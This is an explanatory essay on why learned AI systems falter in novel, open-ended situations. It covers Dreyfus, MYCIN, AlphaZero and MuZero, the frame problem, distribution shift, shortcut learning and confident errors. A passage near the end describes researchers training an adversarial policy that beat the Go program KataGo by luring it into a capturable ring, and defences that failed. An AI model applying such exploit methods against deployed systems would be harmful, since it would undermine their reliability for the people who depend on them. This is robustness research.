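# Why narrow AI systems struggle with novel, open-ended situations, and whether one missing idea blocks human-level AI

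## What do "narrow", "novel" and "open-ended" mean, and how did the debate begin?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built or trained for one task, such as playing chess, or for a fixed family of tasks. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be able to learn and do the range of intellectual work that people can. Since the 1960s, critics have complained that AI systems do well on the tasks their makers planned for but badly in situations their makers didn't foresee. Many also argue that these systems only repeat or recombine what went into them, whereas people invent new concepts, and that AI will not reach human level without another conceptual breakthrough. The physicist David Deutsch has suggested that only one idea may be missing.

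### How a learned system is made

Early AI programs ran on rules that people wrote by hand, while most current systems learn instead. The core of such a system is usually a neural network, a web of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight, and the weights determine which output the network gives for any input. Training typically starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the outputs are good enough.

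In supervised learning, the trainers supply examples together with the right answers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, describes an early example, NETtalk, a network that turned printed text into speech. Its makers gave it several pages of text and, for every string of seven characters, the correct pronunciation of the middle letter. They trained it by backpropagation, which calculates how a change in each weight would affect the gap between the actual output and the desired one, then adjusts the weights to shrink the gap (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*). NETtalk produced noise at first, but after many hours of training, native speakers could easily understand its speech.

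Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the correct answers. The system tries actions, a reward signal measures how well each one worked, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Dreyfus's example is a device that must find the shortest way across a city without being shown the route. At each intersection it chooses a direction and records the distance to the next intersection. It also keeps an estimate of the shortest remaining distance from every intersection. After each move, an algorithm compares the estimates for the old and new intersections, makes a good turn more likely on the next trip, and corrects the old estimate. A backgammon program that used the same idea, along with some other mechanisms, reached the level of a good human tournament player after playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

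A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers give the network the start of a passage, have it predict what comes next, and adjust its weights to make the text that actually follows more likely. They usually then train the model further by reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that pass an automatic check.

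A system's training distribution is the range of cases it trained on and how often each kind appeared. Developers commonly assume that the cases a system meets in use will be similar. *NovGrid* (2022), which introduces a test environment for reinforcement learning, accepts that this is true in some settings, but names health care and freight driving as work where a system will have to respond to things that were not in its training.

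### Three degrees of novelty

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) describes novelty as specific to the agent. For example, the same object on a city pavement can be new to one parcel-delivery robot and familiar to another.

The mildest case is a new instance of a known kind. The robot encounters a rubbish bin with a shape and colour that were not in its training data. If training went well, the software still classifies it as a bin and the robot steers round it. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning* handles such cases by comparing the system's internal representation of the item with its representations of the training examples in each known class. The paper also distinguishes novel items from outliers. A parcel of very unusual weight is an outlier, but it is not novel to a robot that has carried one like it before.

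A new combination of known elements is harder to handle. Suppose training covered dogs, steps and front doors, and today a dog is asleep on the top step, against the door where the parcel should go. Each element is familiar, but the arrangement and the right response to it are new.

The third degree is something for which the system has no category. It is harder to picture because any description of it supplies the missing category. Suppose a funeral procession crosses the robot's route. The software has categories for pedestrians, slow cars and free space, but none for a line of mourners that people don't cut through. It detects a gap between two pedestrians, and the robot drives into it.

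*RAPid-Learn* (2022), a method for helping robots recover from such surprises, builds this third degree into its formal definition. The set of new entities, E′, shares no members with E, the set of entities the agent has terms for (E′ ∩ E = ∅). The same is true of states of the world and of operators, which are the agent's descriptions of possible actions. The new properties and relations are also unknown to the agent. The agent can still produce a plan, but the plan fails when the agent carries it out because its knowledge is incomplete, as happens with the robot's route through the procession.

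Other researchers use a looser test. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme on novelty that, according to *NovPhy* (2023), defined a situation as novel if it violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. A working group in the programme sorted these violations into eight levels, including new objects, actions, relations and goals. The looser test covers more cases but obscures the differences between them. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives the example of a system whose model assumes missiles have a maximum range of 50 kilometres, and which then meets one that flies 51. Changing one number would correct that model, but it would not give the delivery robot the concept of a funeral.

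Researchers call a setting a closed world when its objects, actions, outcomes and goal are all fixed in advance, as in chess. *NovelGym* (2024), another test environment, defines a closed world as one where the agent has every concept relevant to the task before it starts. A situation is open-ended when nobody can list all the relevant objects, actions, outcomes or goals beforehand. A pavement is open-ended because the designers could add funerals to the robot's categories and still leave out street parties, sinkholes and children who want to ride on it.

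### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Critics also doubt that machines can produce anything truly new. The usual vocabulary for this question comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) calls an idea or artifact creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to the person who has the idea or new in history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone mending a torn sleeve has had a creative idea, even though Shakespeare had it first.

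Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an accepted style of thinking, which has its own mostly unspoken rules. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a lane that was already on the map. Her examples include AARON, a program that generated thousands of line drawings in a set style, good enough for galleries to exhibit. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style, so that people can have previously unthinkable ideas. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that assumption, proposed that benzene was a ring, and opened up a new branch of chemistry.

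Critics use "recombination" to mean making something new by joining or varying known elements. This covers the first kind and much of the second, but critics say machines never get to the third. Boden disagreed. Some programs of her day already altered their own rules at random and produced startling images. She thought such changes were easy to make, and that the hard part was judging which results were worth keeping, which a human viewer had to do. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) even ranks combination as the hardest kind for a computer, because apt combinations draw on a vast stock of everyday and cultural knowledge that no program then had. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, have since removed much of that obstacle.

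She also conceded that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation. Any rule change, however small, allows something the old rules did not, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Disputes over whether a machine has had a truly new idea often depend on that judgement.

### Block worlds, Dreyfus and MYCIN

Around 1970 the most admired AI program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It took typed English commands and questions about a simulated scene of blocks, pyramids and a box. If a user told it which blocks he owned and then asked whether he owned the box, it correctly answered no.

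In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970), two leaders of the MIT laboratory, called such simplified settings "micro-worlds". They described a micro-world as a "fairyland" and said that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. AI did well by human standards on puzzles and games, but where a task involved space, time or people's desires, programs hardly approached the ability of a small child. Minsky and Papert proposed building many micro-worlds and learning to use them together. They discussed part of a children's story in which Janet tells a boy that his ball isn't very good and offers her lollipop for it. To see that she is bargaining, a program would need knowledge about owning, persuading, pretending, the value of sweets and much else. They wrote that the list looked endless but was "only large",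 and guessed that fewer than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence in the real world.

Dreyfus denied that the list would ever be complete. His best example is how SHRDLU handled ownership. As the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had pointed out, the program tested whether someone owned a thing by checking whether the thing had the tag "owned". Nothing in the program connected this tag to buying, to receipts, or to treating one's own things differently from other people's. Dreyfus argued that those practices make sense only within everyday life as a whole. In his view, the worlds of business and theatre are parts of that life and can't be understood without the rest, whereas a block world is an isolated domain, so no number of block worlds will add up to the world people live in.

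For a time, events supported his view. By the mid-1970s, the MIT group admitted in its funding proposals that extending SHRDLU's kind of ability to larger worlds had not been straightforward, and Winograd came to describe the programs of that period as brittle. This was evidence against writing down common sense piece by piece, but the work had stopped too early to show that the list was endless.

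John McCarthy, a founder of AI, also begins his criticism of expert systems with the word "brittle", in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). An expert system is a program that encodes a specialist's knowledge of one domain, usually as hand-written rules. The best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Doctors answered questions about symptoms, suspected bacteria and laboratory results, and the program matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. In its own field, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

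McCarthy examined what MYCIN could represent. Its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user entered a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response", which at least alerted the doctor. Its response to cholera was worse, because nothing in the output warned the user that the program could not represent dying. If a user reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing more. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before then. McCarthy acknowledged that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, so the program was usable as long as its user supplied the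 common sense.

McCarthy and Dreyfus drew different lessons from failures like these. McCarthy thought researchers could eventually express common sense in formal terms, and called a better understanding of common sense the key problem facing AI. Dreyfus thought it was mostly skill, which people pick up by living and no set of statements captures. That argument didn't rule out machines that learn, and by 1992 he had to give his view of neural networks.

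He gave neural networks little more credit. In a story he told, an army project trained a network to pick out photographs of forests with tanks in them. It did well even on pictures held back from training, but failed when the researchers took new ones. The original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. The story may be a legend, but it illustrates his point that examples alone do not determine which generalisation a network will learn. He added that in supervised learning, much of the intelligence belongs to the people who choose the examples, and after an upheaval like the 1973 oil crisis even they may not know the right answers. He considered reinforcement learning a step in the right direction, but someone still had to write the rule for the reward, and human life offers no simple one. He thought a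 "breakthrough" would be necessary. He expected neural networks to get their "deserved chance to fail", but they became the basis of modern AI.

### Does "narrow" still fit?

The word "narrow" suits a chess engine, which plays one game and cannot even take a request for a translation or a diagnosis as input, but it does not suit a language model of 2026 well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, records scores above 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, and a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. General-purpose systems also wrote and debugged code, made images and short films, and were beginning to process sensor data to guide robots. Models have improved since, but their performance then was uneven. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the same findings,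 systems that excelled in complex contexts still failed at simple tasks such as counting objects.

Some writers keep the word "narrow" but change its meaning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that the textbook definition, intelligence confined to a single task or domain, no longer works. Calling a language model narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a domain meaningless, and calling it general because it does many things within language removes the distinction between narrow and general. The book proposes to measure narrowness separately from ability, so that a very capable system can be very narrow, and it classes most large models as narrow. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition of "general" either, and notes that many proposed definitions come from companies and are shaped by those companies' products. It also reports speculation, including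 from Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI.

The argument has shifted from how many tasks a system can do to whether a system that can do a great many still struggles with novel situations. A language model trained on many accounts of funerals has a category for the procession that defeated the delivery robot, and it will mention rehydration if asked about cholera. Critics say this shows only that developers have widened the training distribution, and that systems still fail in the same ways outside it. Defenders answer that training on so many different tasks also makes a system better at tasks it has never seen. To decide between them, researchers need cases that are certainly new to the model, which are hard to find when its training text includes a large share of what people have put online.

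## Why does mastery of a game not carry over to the open world?

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, estimates that chess has about 10^47 possible positions. By the middle of most games, a program faces a position it has never encountered, and the best programs still play it better than any person. But every such position is a new combination of the same pieces on the same 64 squares. The rules guarantee that no new kind of piece will appear and that the aim will not change during the game. They also provide a good deal more, and a learning program relies on all of it.

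### What the rules provide

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, shows this most clearly. Its predecessor AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles at the board game Go, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned from records of expert human play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) then presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

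AlphaZero had no human games to study and no advice on strategy. It did have the rules, which gave it five things:

- A complete description of the state. The positions of the pieces, plus a few facts about the game so far, such as whether a player may still castle, settle everything that can happen next. AlphaZero receives them as a stack of 8 × 8 grids.
- A list of legal moves. AlphaZero's output has a slot for each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero.
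- A perfect simulator. For any position and any move, the rules determine the next position exactly.
- An unambiguous result. A game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Go needed some tidying up, because the scoring rules people use are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their borders. The developers trained on a stricter set of scoring rules instead.
- Unlimited cheap practice. A game costs nothing but computing time, and AlphaZero took about 40 milliseconds over each chess move in training.

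### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The list p gives each move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The number v estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program then tests these guesses by looking ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, using 800 simulations per move in training. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches one that the network has not yet evaluated. At every step along the way it takes the move a with the highest value of

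Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and the sum is the total number of simulations that have tried any move b from the same position. The constant k controls how much the program explores. Q raises the score of moves that have turned out well, and the rest of the formula raises the score of moves that the network finds promising but few simulations have tried.

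Suppose k is 1 and simulations have passed through a position 100 times. Move A has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.4 and 79 tries, so it scores 0.5 + 0.4 × 10/80 = 0.55. Move B has an average value of 0.3 and a probability of 0.3, but only nine tries, so it scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.6, and the next simulation tries it.

When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that value to the averages of the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program converts the number of tries for each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and chooses its actual move from these. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules give the result, z. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

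(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network's prediction of the winner was far off. The term −π · log p is smallest when the network's initial move probabilities match those from the search. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in particular games. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

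The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate. Silver and colleagues measured the difference in AlphaGo Zero, which learned in almost the same way. A version that played the move the network ranked highest, without search, had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program with search reached 5,185. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

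*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the final results for AlphaZero. The program trained for nine hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 16 more to train the networks. The chess run in the 2017 paper also lasted nine hours and took 44 million games. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost six. It won 91.2% of its games against the champion shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

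ARC Prize (2024), which runs a competition for AI that can learn new tasks, claimed at its launch that no system trained for one game can "simply be retrained toward another", and that researchers have had to rebuild their systems for each game. AlphaZero is a counterexample, since one algorithm mastered three games with nearly the same settings. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play shogi, which has a larger board and, in AlphaZero's encoding, 11,259 possible moves. Only the method carried over, and only because shogi's rules provide the same five things.

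### Running a shop with the same method

Suppose someone wants to use AlphaZero's method to run a small hardware shop, deciding what to stock, what to charge and when to open. The shop lacks all five things, but the effect of losing each one is easier to see if we remove them one at a time.

The network's estimates get worse when the description of the state is incomplete. The shop's computer can record stock, cash and sales, but it has no record that the builder who buys most of the paint is about to retire. Two weeks that look identical in the records can turn out very differently, and the best the network can do is predict the average. Some games have this problem too, such as poker, where players can't see each other's cards. Silver and colleagues described their method as most directly applicable to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one side's gain is the other's loss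 and nothing is hidden.

The list of moves matters because the network has one output slot per move, and the search cannot try a move that has no slot, however long it runs. A designer can provide slots for reordering nails and for cutting the price of paint by 5%, and training may teach the program to use them well. But the program will never start a key-cutting service or lend a regular customer a ladder unless the designer provided slots for those too.

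Without a simulator, the program cannot search. To look one step ahead, it must know what follows from a move, and no rulebook specifies what customers will do if light bulbs cost more. Without search, π contains nothing that was not already in p, so the network learns to imitate its own guesses. It could still learn from real results, as simpler kinds of reinforcement learning do, but it would no longer have the stronger moves found by search to learn from.

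There may also be no clear result to learn from. A shop, unlike a game, has no final position to score. An owner can raise this year's profit by running down the stock or by overcharging customers who will go elsewhere next year, and she may also care about things besides profit, such as having Sundays off. Someone has to choose a number to represent success and a date on which to measure it. This was Dreyfus's complaint about reward rules. In AlphaZero's loop, a bad choice harms both training and search, because the loss pulls v towards the wrong target and v then guides the search.

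Finally, a shop can't provide as much practice as a game. If the shop needed a week to test each policy, 44 million trials would take more than 800,000 years. AlphaZero also began with random moves, and a shop that set its prices at random would soon go bankrupt. Human shopkeepers need far fewer trials because they already know a lot about money, tools and other people. Language models also start with some of that knowledge, which is one reason AI companies have been willing to test them in real shops.

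### The frame problem

Researchers who tried to write the rulebook that the open world lacks, by describing everyday actions in formal logic, had trouble capturing what an action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: after you paint an object it has the new colour, and after you move an object it is in the new place. If you paint a red object blue and then move it from the house to the garden, a logical program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

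The programmer therefore has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. These statements are called frame axioms, and describing M actions and N properties takes almost M × N of them. Selling a lamp, an example from Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998), changes who owns it but not its colour, the rent or the price of nails. Describing a shop with 200 kinds of action and 1,000 properties would take nearly 200,000 frame axioms.

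A much shorter approach is a general default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The default has an open-ended list of exceptions. For instance, moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because it never lets a new fact cancel an old conclusion. Logicians responded with systems in which new facts can cancel conclusions, and they have more or less solved the problem in this technical form.

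Philosophers use the same name for the harder question of how a system can tell what is relevant. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. Relevance depends on context. Dreyfus argued that a program would need further rules to recognise the context, then a wider context in which to apply those rules, and so on without end. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that in principle anything could be relevant to anything else. Defenders of AI point out that people also overlook things, so a machine need not be perfect. Fodor accepted that people take shortcuts, but replied that designers still wouldn't know which facts a machine can safely ignore.

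The rules of chess determine which facts matter. It matters whether the king has moved, because a king that has moved can't castle, but it never matters who is watching.

These arguments were aimed at programs that store their knowledge as sentences, and philosophers disagree about whether they also apply to neural networks. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested whether 13 language models could identify relevant facts. Each model received ten facts about a city, including a building that might collapse, a train delay and some mimosa in bloom, and had to decide which affected a visitor's route to a library. The models then had to revise the route after a path closed and the visitor asked to go on to a museum by train. Several commercial models scored consistently well over five attempts, though on a scale that Oka devised. Picking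 the relevant facts from a list of ten is also much easier than noticing a relevant fact that is not on the list.

*ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, found mistakes closer to the original problem. The models sometimes changed the state of objects that an action didn't affect, and sometimes failed to update objects that it did. They also invented extra conditions for actions that were already possible. The error rates in both 2025 studies are out of date, but together the studies suggest that learned systems can judge what is relevant, with varying accuracy. The models got many cases right without anyone writing the endless rules that Dreyfus thought a machine would need.

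### Small worlds and large ones

The statistician Leonard Savage met the same difficulty in the theory of rational choice. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) gives the example of making an omelette. You have five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two possible states of the egg and three possible acts give six outcomes to compare, from a six-egg omelette to five ruined eggs.

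Savage's theory applies when someone can draw up the whole table before acting, a principle he summed up in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, the principle would require a person to choose a single plan for the rest of their life, with a response ready for everything that might happen, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". People instead confine their attention to a world small enough for the principle to work. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one where there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. Savage admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing a small world and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience, so the theory starts only after someone has decided what is relevant.

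Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, counts a game as a small world "almost by definition". In a large world, he argues, events such as the financial crisis of 2007–08 can force people to reconsider which possibilities are on their list, not just their probabilities. The sociologist Harry Collins makes a related distinction between closed and open sciences.

Savage, however, wrote that planning even a game of chess completely is beyond human powers. Both are right. Nobody can list 10^47 positions, but the rules can generate any of them on demand, which lets AlphaZero examine just the small fraction that seem to matter. The shop is a large world because no procedure generates the possibilities its owner has missed, even though there may be far fewer than 10^47 of them.

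### How far the boundary has moved

Many tasks lack only some of the things that rules provide, and researchers have found ways to do without several of them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known attempt, MuZero, which plans without being given the rules. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search uses a learned world model for all three. One part of the network converts the program's observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state, while a third estimates the best moves and the likely outcome. The search runs entirely on hidden states, which need not resemble a board as long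 as they lead to accurate predictions.

MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. This shows that a program can learn its own simulator, at least where it can practise enough. MuZero was still given the legal moves for the actual position and the true rewards. It also needed about 20 billion frames of play in Atari, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. Searching for longer kept improving its play at Go, but in Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected this was because its model of the Atari games was less accurate. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a use outside games, in video compression, where a computer can measure the result and repeat the task as often as needed.

 

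When an AI system cannot easily practice a task, developers can often build a simulator. They can train a robot in thousands of simulated rooms with different floors, lighting and furniture, so that a real room is less likely to fall outside its training distribution. This helps the robot handle new instances and combinations of familiar things, but it helps less with new kinds of events, because the simulator contains only the kinds its designers put in.

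Mathematics and programming are a bigger challenge to the contrast between games and the world. Neither is a game, and nobody can list the useful moves in advance, since a proof may depend on a definition that no one has thought of before. But a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, can clearly establish whether any proof in its formal language is valid, and a computer can run new code against a set of tests in seconds. A language model can therefore make a vast number of attempts and learn from the ones that pass. With clear results and quick practice, a system can improve a great deal without a fixed list of moves, although a valid proof may be of a theorem that nobody needs, and tests catch only the faults that their writers thought to look for.

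Language models have also weakened other parts of the contrast. They can suggest anything that can be put into words, including a key-cutting service, and can read a description of the shop without a designer first having to fit it into a grid. They have also picked up a rough idea from human writing of how customers respond to higher prices. In the shop, they still lack quick, reliable feedback on each decision and the chance to make millions of mistakes without consequences. They also have to judge for themselves which possibilities to consider, and they have the least to guide them in situations unlike any that people have written about. ARC-AGI-3, a later test from ARC Prize, examines a simpler version of this problem by giving systems unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal.

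The useful distinction now is between tasks where someone can check an attempt quickly and with few resources and tasks where nobody can. Chess is in the first group, as is a good deal of science and engineering, at least in part, while running a shop for ten years or bringing up a child is in the second.

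## What goes wrong inside a learned system when it meets something new?

When nobody can check a system's decisions one by one, people have to judge it by its test results. Developers usually keep some examples out of training and measure how often the system gets them right. A good score is evidence only about cases like the ones in the test.

### What the guarantees assume

Statistical learning theory puts this in exact terms. Suppose training picks one rule out of H candidates, and the n training examples and all future cases come independently from the same distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's error rate on future cases is within

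√( ln(2H/δ) / (2n) )

of its error rate on the training examples. With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.03. A rule that gets 1% of the training examples wrong will therefore, with 95% confidence, get no more than about 4% of future cases wrong. Large neural networks have far too many possible weights for this simple version to be useful. Theorists have more complicated bounds for them, but the standard ones start from the same assumption.

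The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. Suppose the delivery robot meets a funeral procession on one trip in 1,000 and drives into it every time. That adds just 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. If the company moves the robot to a street beside a cemetery, with a procession on every third trip, the error rate rises above 33%, even though the robot hasn't changed. Researchers call this difference between the training cases and later ones distribution shift. Once it happens, the formula no longer puts any limit on the error rate.

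Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how large the error can get. Suppose the true rule is y = x², and the training examples are at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, where y is 0, 1, 4 and 9. The line with the smallest total squared error is y = 3x − 1. It predicts −1, 2, 5 and 8, so it is off by exactly 1 at each point. New test points from the same range would give similarly small errors, because the line is never off by more than 1.25 between 0 and 3. At x = 10, well outside that range, the line predicts 29, but the correct value is 100.

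The errors of 1 are at least a clue that a straight line is too simple. A more flexible method could fit all four points exactly and still be wrong elsewhere. The curve y = x² + 0.01·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) goes through every training point and stays within 0.01 of the truth between 0 and 3, but at x = 10 it gives 150.4 instead of 100. Good scores inside the training range don't show that a system has found the rule, because many other rules give nearly the same answers there.

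Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe a case in which even unlimited, perfect data of one kind would not be enough to identify the physical law. An object circles a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. The pull towards the centre might weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to distance, as a spring's does. Both laws produce the same circle with the same timing, so it is impossible to tell from recordings of the orbit which law applies. But if an experimenter releases the object from rest at distance 2, it accelerates inwards at 1/4 under the first law and at 2 under the second.

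### Shortcuts

Training rewards a network for correct outputs, whatever it relied on to produce them. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, like the shadows in Dreyfus's story about the tanks. In a documented medical example, John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost without error, so a network trained to detect pneumonia could do well partly by recognising the hospital. In three of five comparisons, performance was significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals not in the training data.

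Game-playing agents had the same weakness. In Breakout, an Atari game, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues took agents that had learned to play it well through a standard reinforcement learning method, then altered the game slightly, such as by raising the paddle or adding a wall in the middle of the screen. The agents' scores fell sharply. A person who understood that the paddle must meet the ball would barely have noticed the higher paddle. Developers can fix this particular fault by varying the paddle's height during training, but only if they anticipate the change.

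Shortcuts can be hard to spot when the task seems to require real understanding. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks to predict the next move in 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which the current position determines which moves are legal. The networks' top predictions were almost always legal, but a further test indicated that a network had recovered only about as much of the position as it needed to predict legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, yet the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

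This affected what the networks learned next. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on small sets of new tasks that depended on the board, then measured how well they told different boards apart, with 1 being a perfect score. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.63 on pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves.

### Missing categories

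Even without shortcuts, a system can go wrong because the right category isn't on its list. A typical classifier gives each category a score, then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the delivery robot's software scores the funeral procession 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "free space" and 0 for "slow car". The probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Because they always add up to 100%, no probability is left for the possibility that the designers' list is incomplete.

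Designers can add a category for "something else", but they need training examples for it and can only supply things they have thought of. They can also have the robot stop whenever its top probability falls below a threshold, which works if unfamiliar things reliably produce low probabilities.

### Confident errors

In 2019 Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved that a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer far from the training data. Plotted against the input, each of the network's scores is made up of flat pieces joined at the edges. If you keep multiplying an input by larger numbers, it eventually reaches the last piece, where the gaps between the scores almost always keep growing. Doubling the robot's scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of "pedestrian" from 67% to 87%, and doubling them again raises it to 98%. Real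 surprises are seldom enlarged versions of ordinary inputs, but the proof means that a high probability is no evidence that the network has seen anything similar.

The most striking confident errors came from KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (first released in 2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

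Even with all the advantages that a game's fixed rules provide, a system's training may not cover everything that can happen. KataGo's practice games were only a small sample of what the rules of Go allow, and probably contained few rings like these, since neither side had learned to aim for them.

KataGo's developers and other researchers then tried to repair the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on positions people had constructed to resemble the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack. But newly trained attackers beat all three defended versions, mostly with variations on the same ring, so the defences had covered only particular examples of the trick rather than the general idea.

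### Errors that build up

A system that acts or predicts in many steps has to build on its own earlier output. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes can't be corrected, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A mistake can also put the system in a situation that its training didn't include, where further mistakes are more likely.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, saw this happen with simulated planets. They gave a transformer the first 50 positions of an orbit and had it generate the next 50, feeding each prediction back in as input. The first errors were small, but they grew so quickly that the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. In training, the network had only continued from correct positions. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to those positions, it learned to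 continue from slightly wrong ones and its orbits became much more accurate, though too much noise made them worse again.

Another remedy is to build some of the physics into the system. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, compared two systems that learned to predict a pendulum's motion from images. Both were trained to predict one step ahead, then tested on predicting 400 steps, or 20 seconds, from only two images. The first repeatedly predicted features of the next image. The second estimated the pendulum's position and speed once, then calculated its later motion using equations. It had learned how the pendulum's energy depends on its position, which the equations required. Its typical error in the angle was 13 degrees, compared with about 50 for the first system. For a pendulum that gradually slows down, the error was less than 3 degrees, compared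 with 65. However, people had supplied the general form of the equations, which they could do only because they already understood pendulums.

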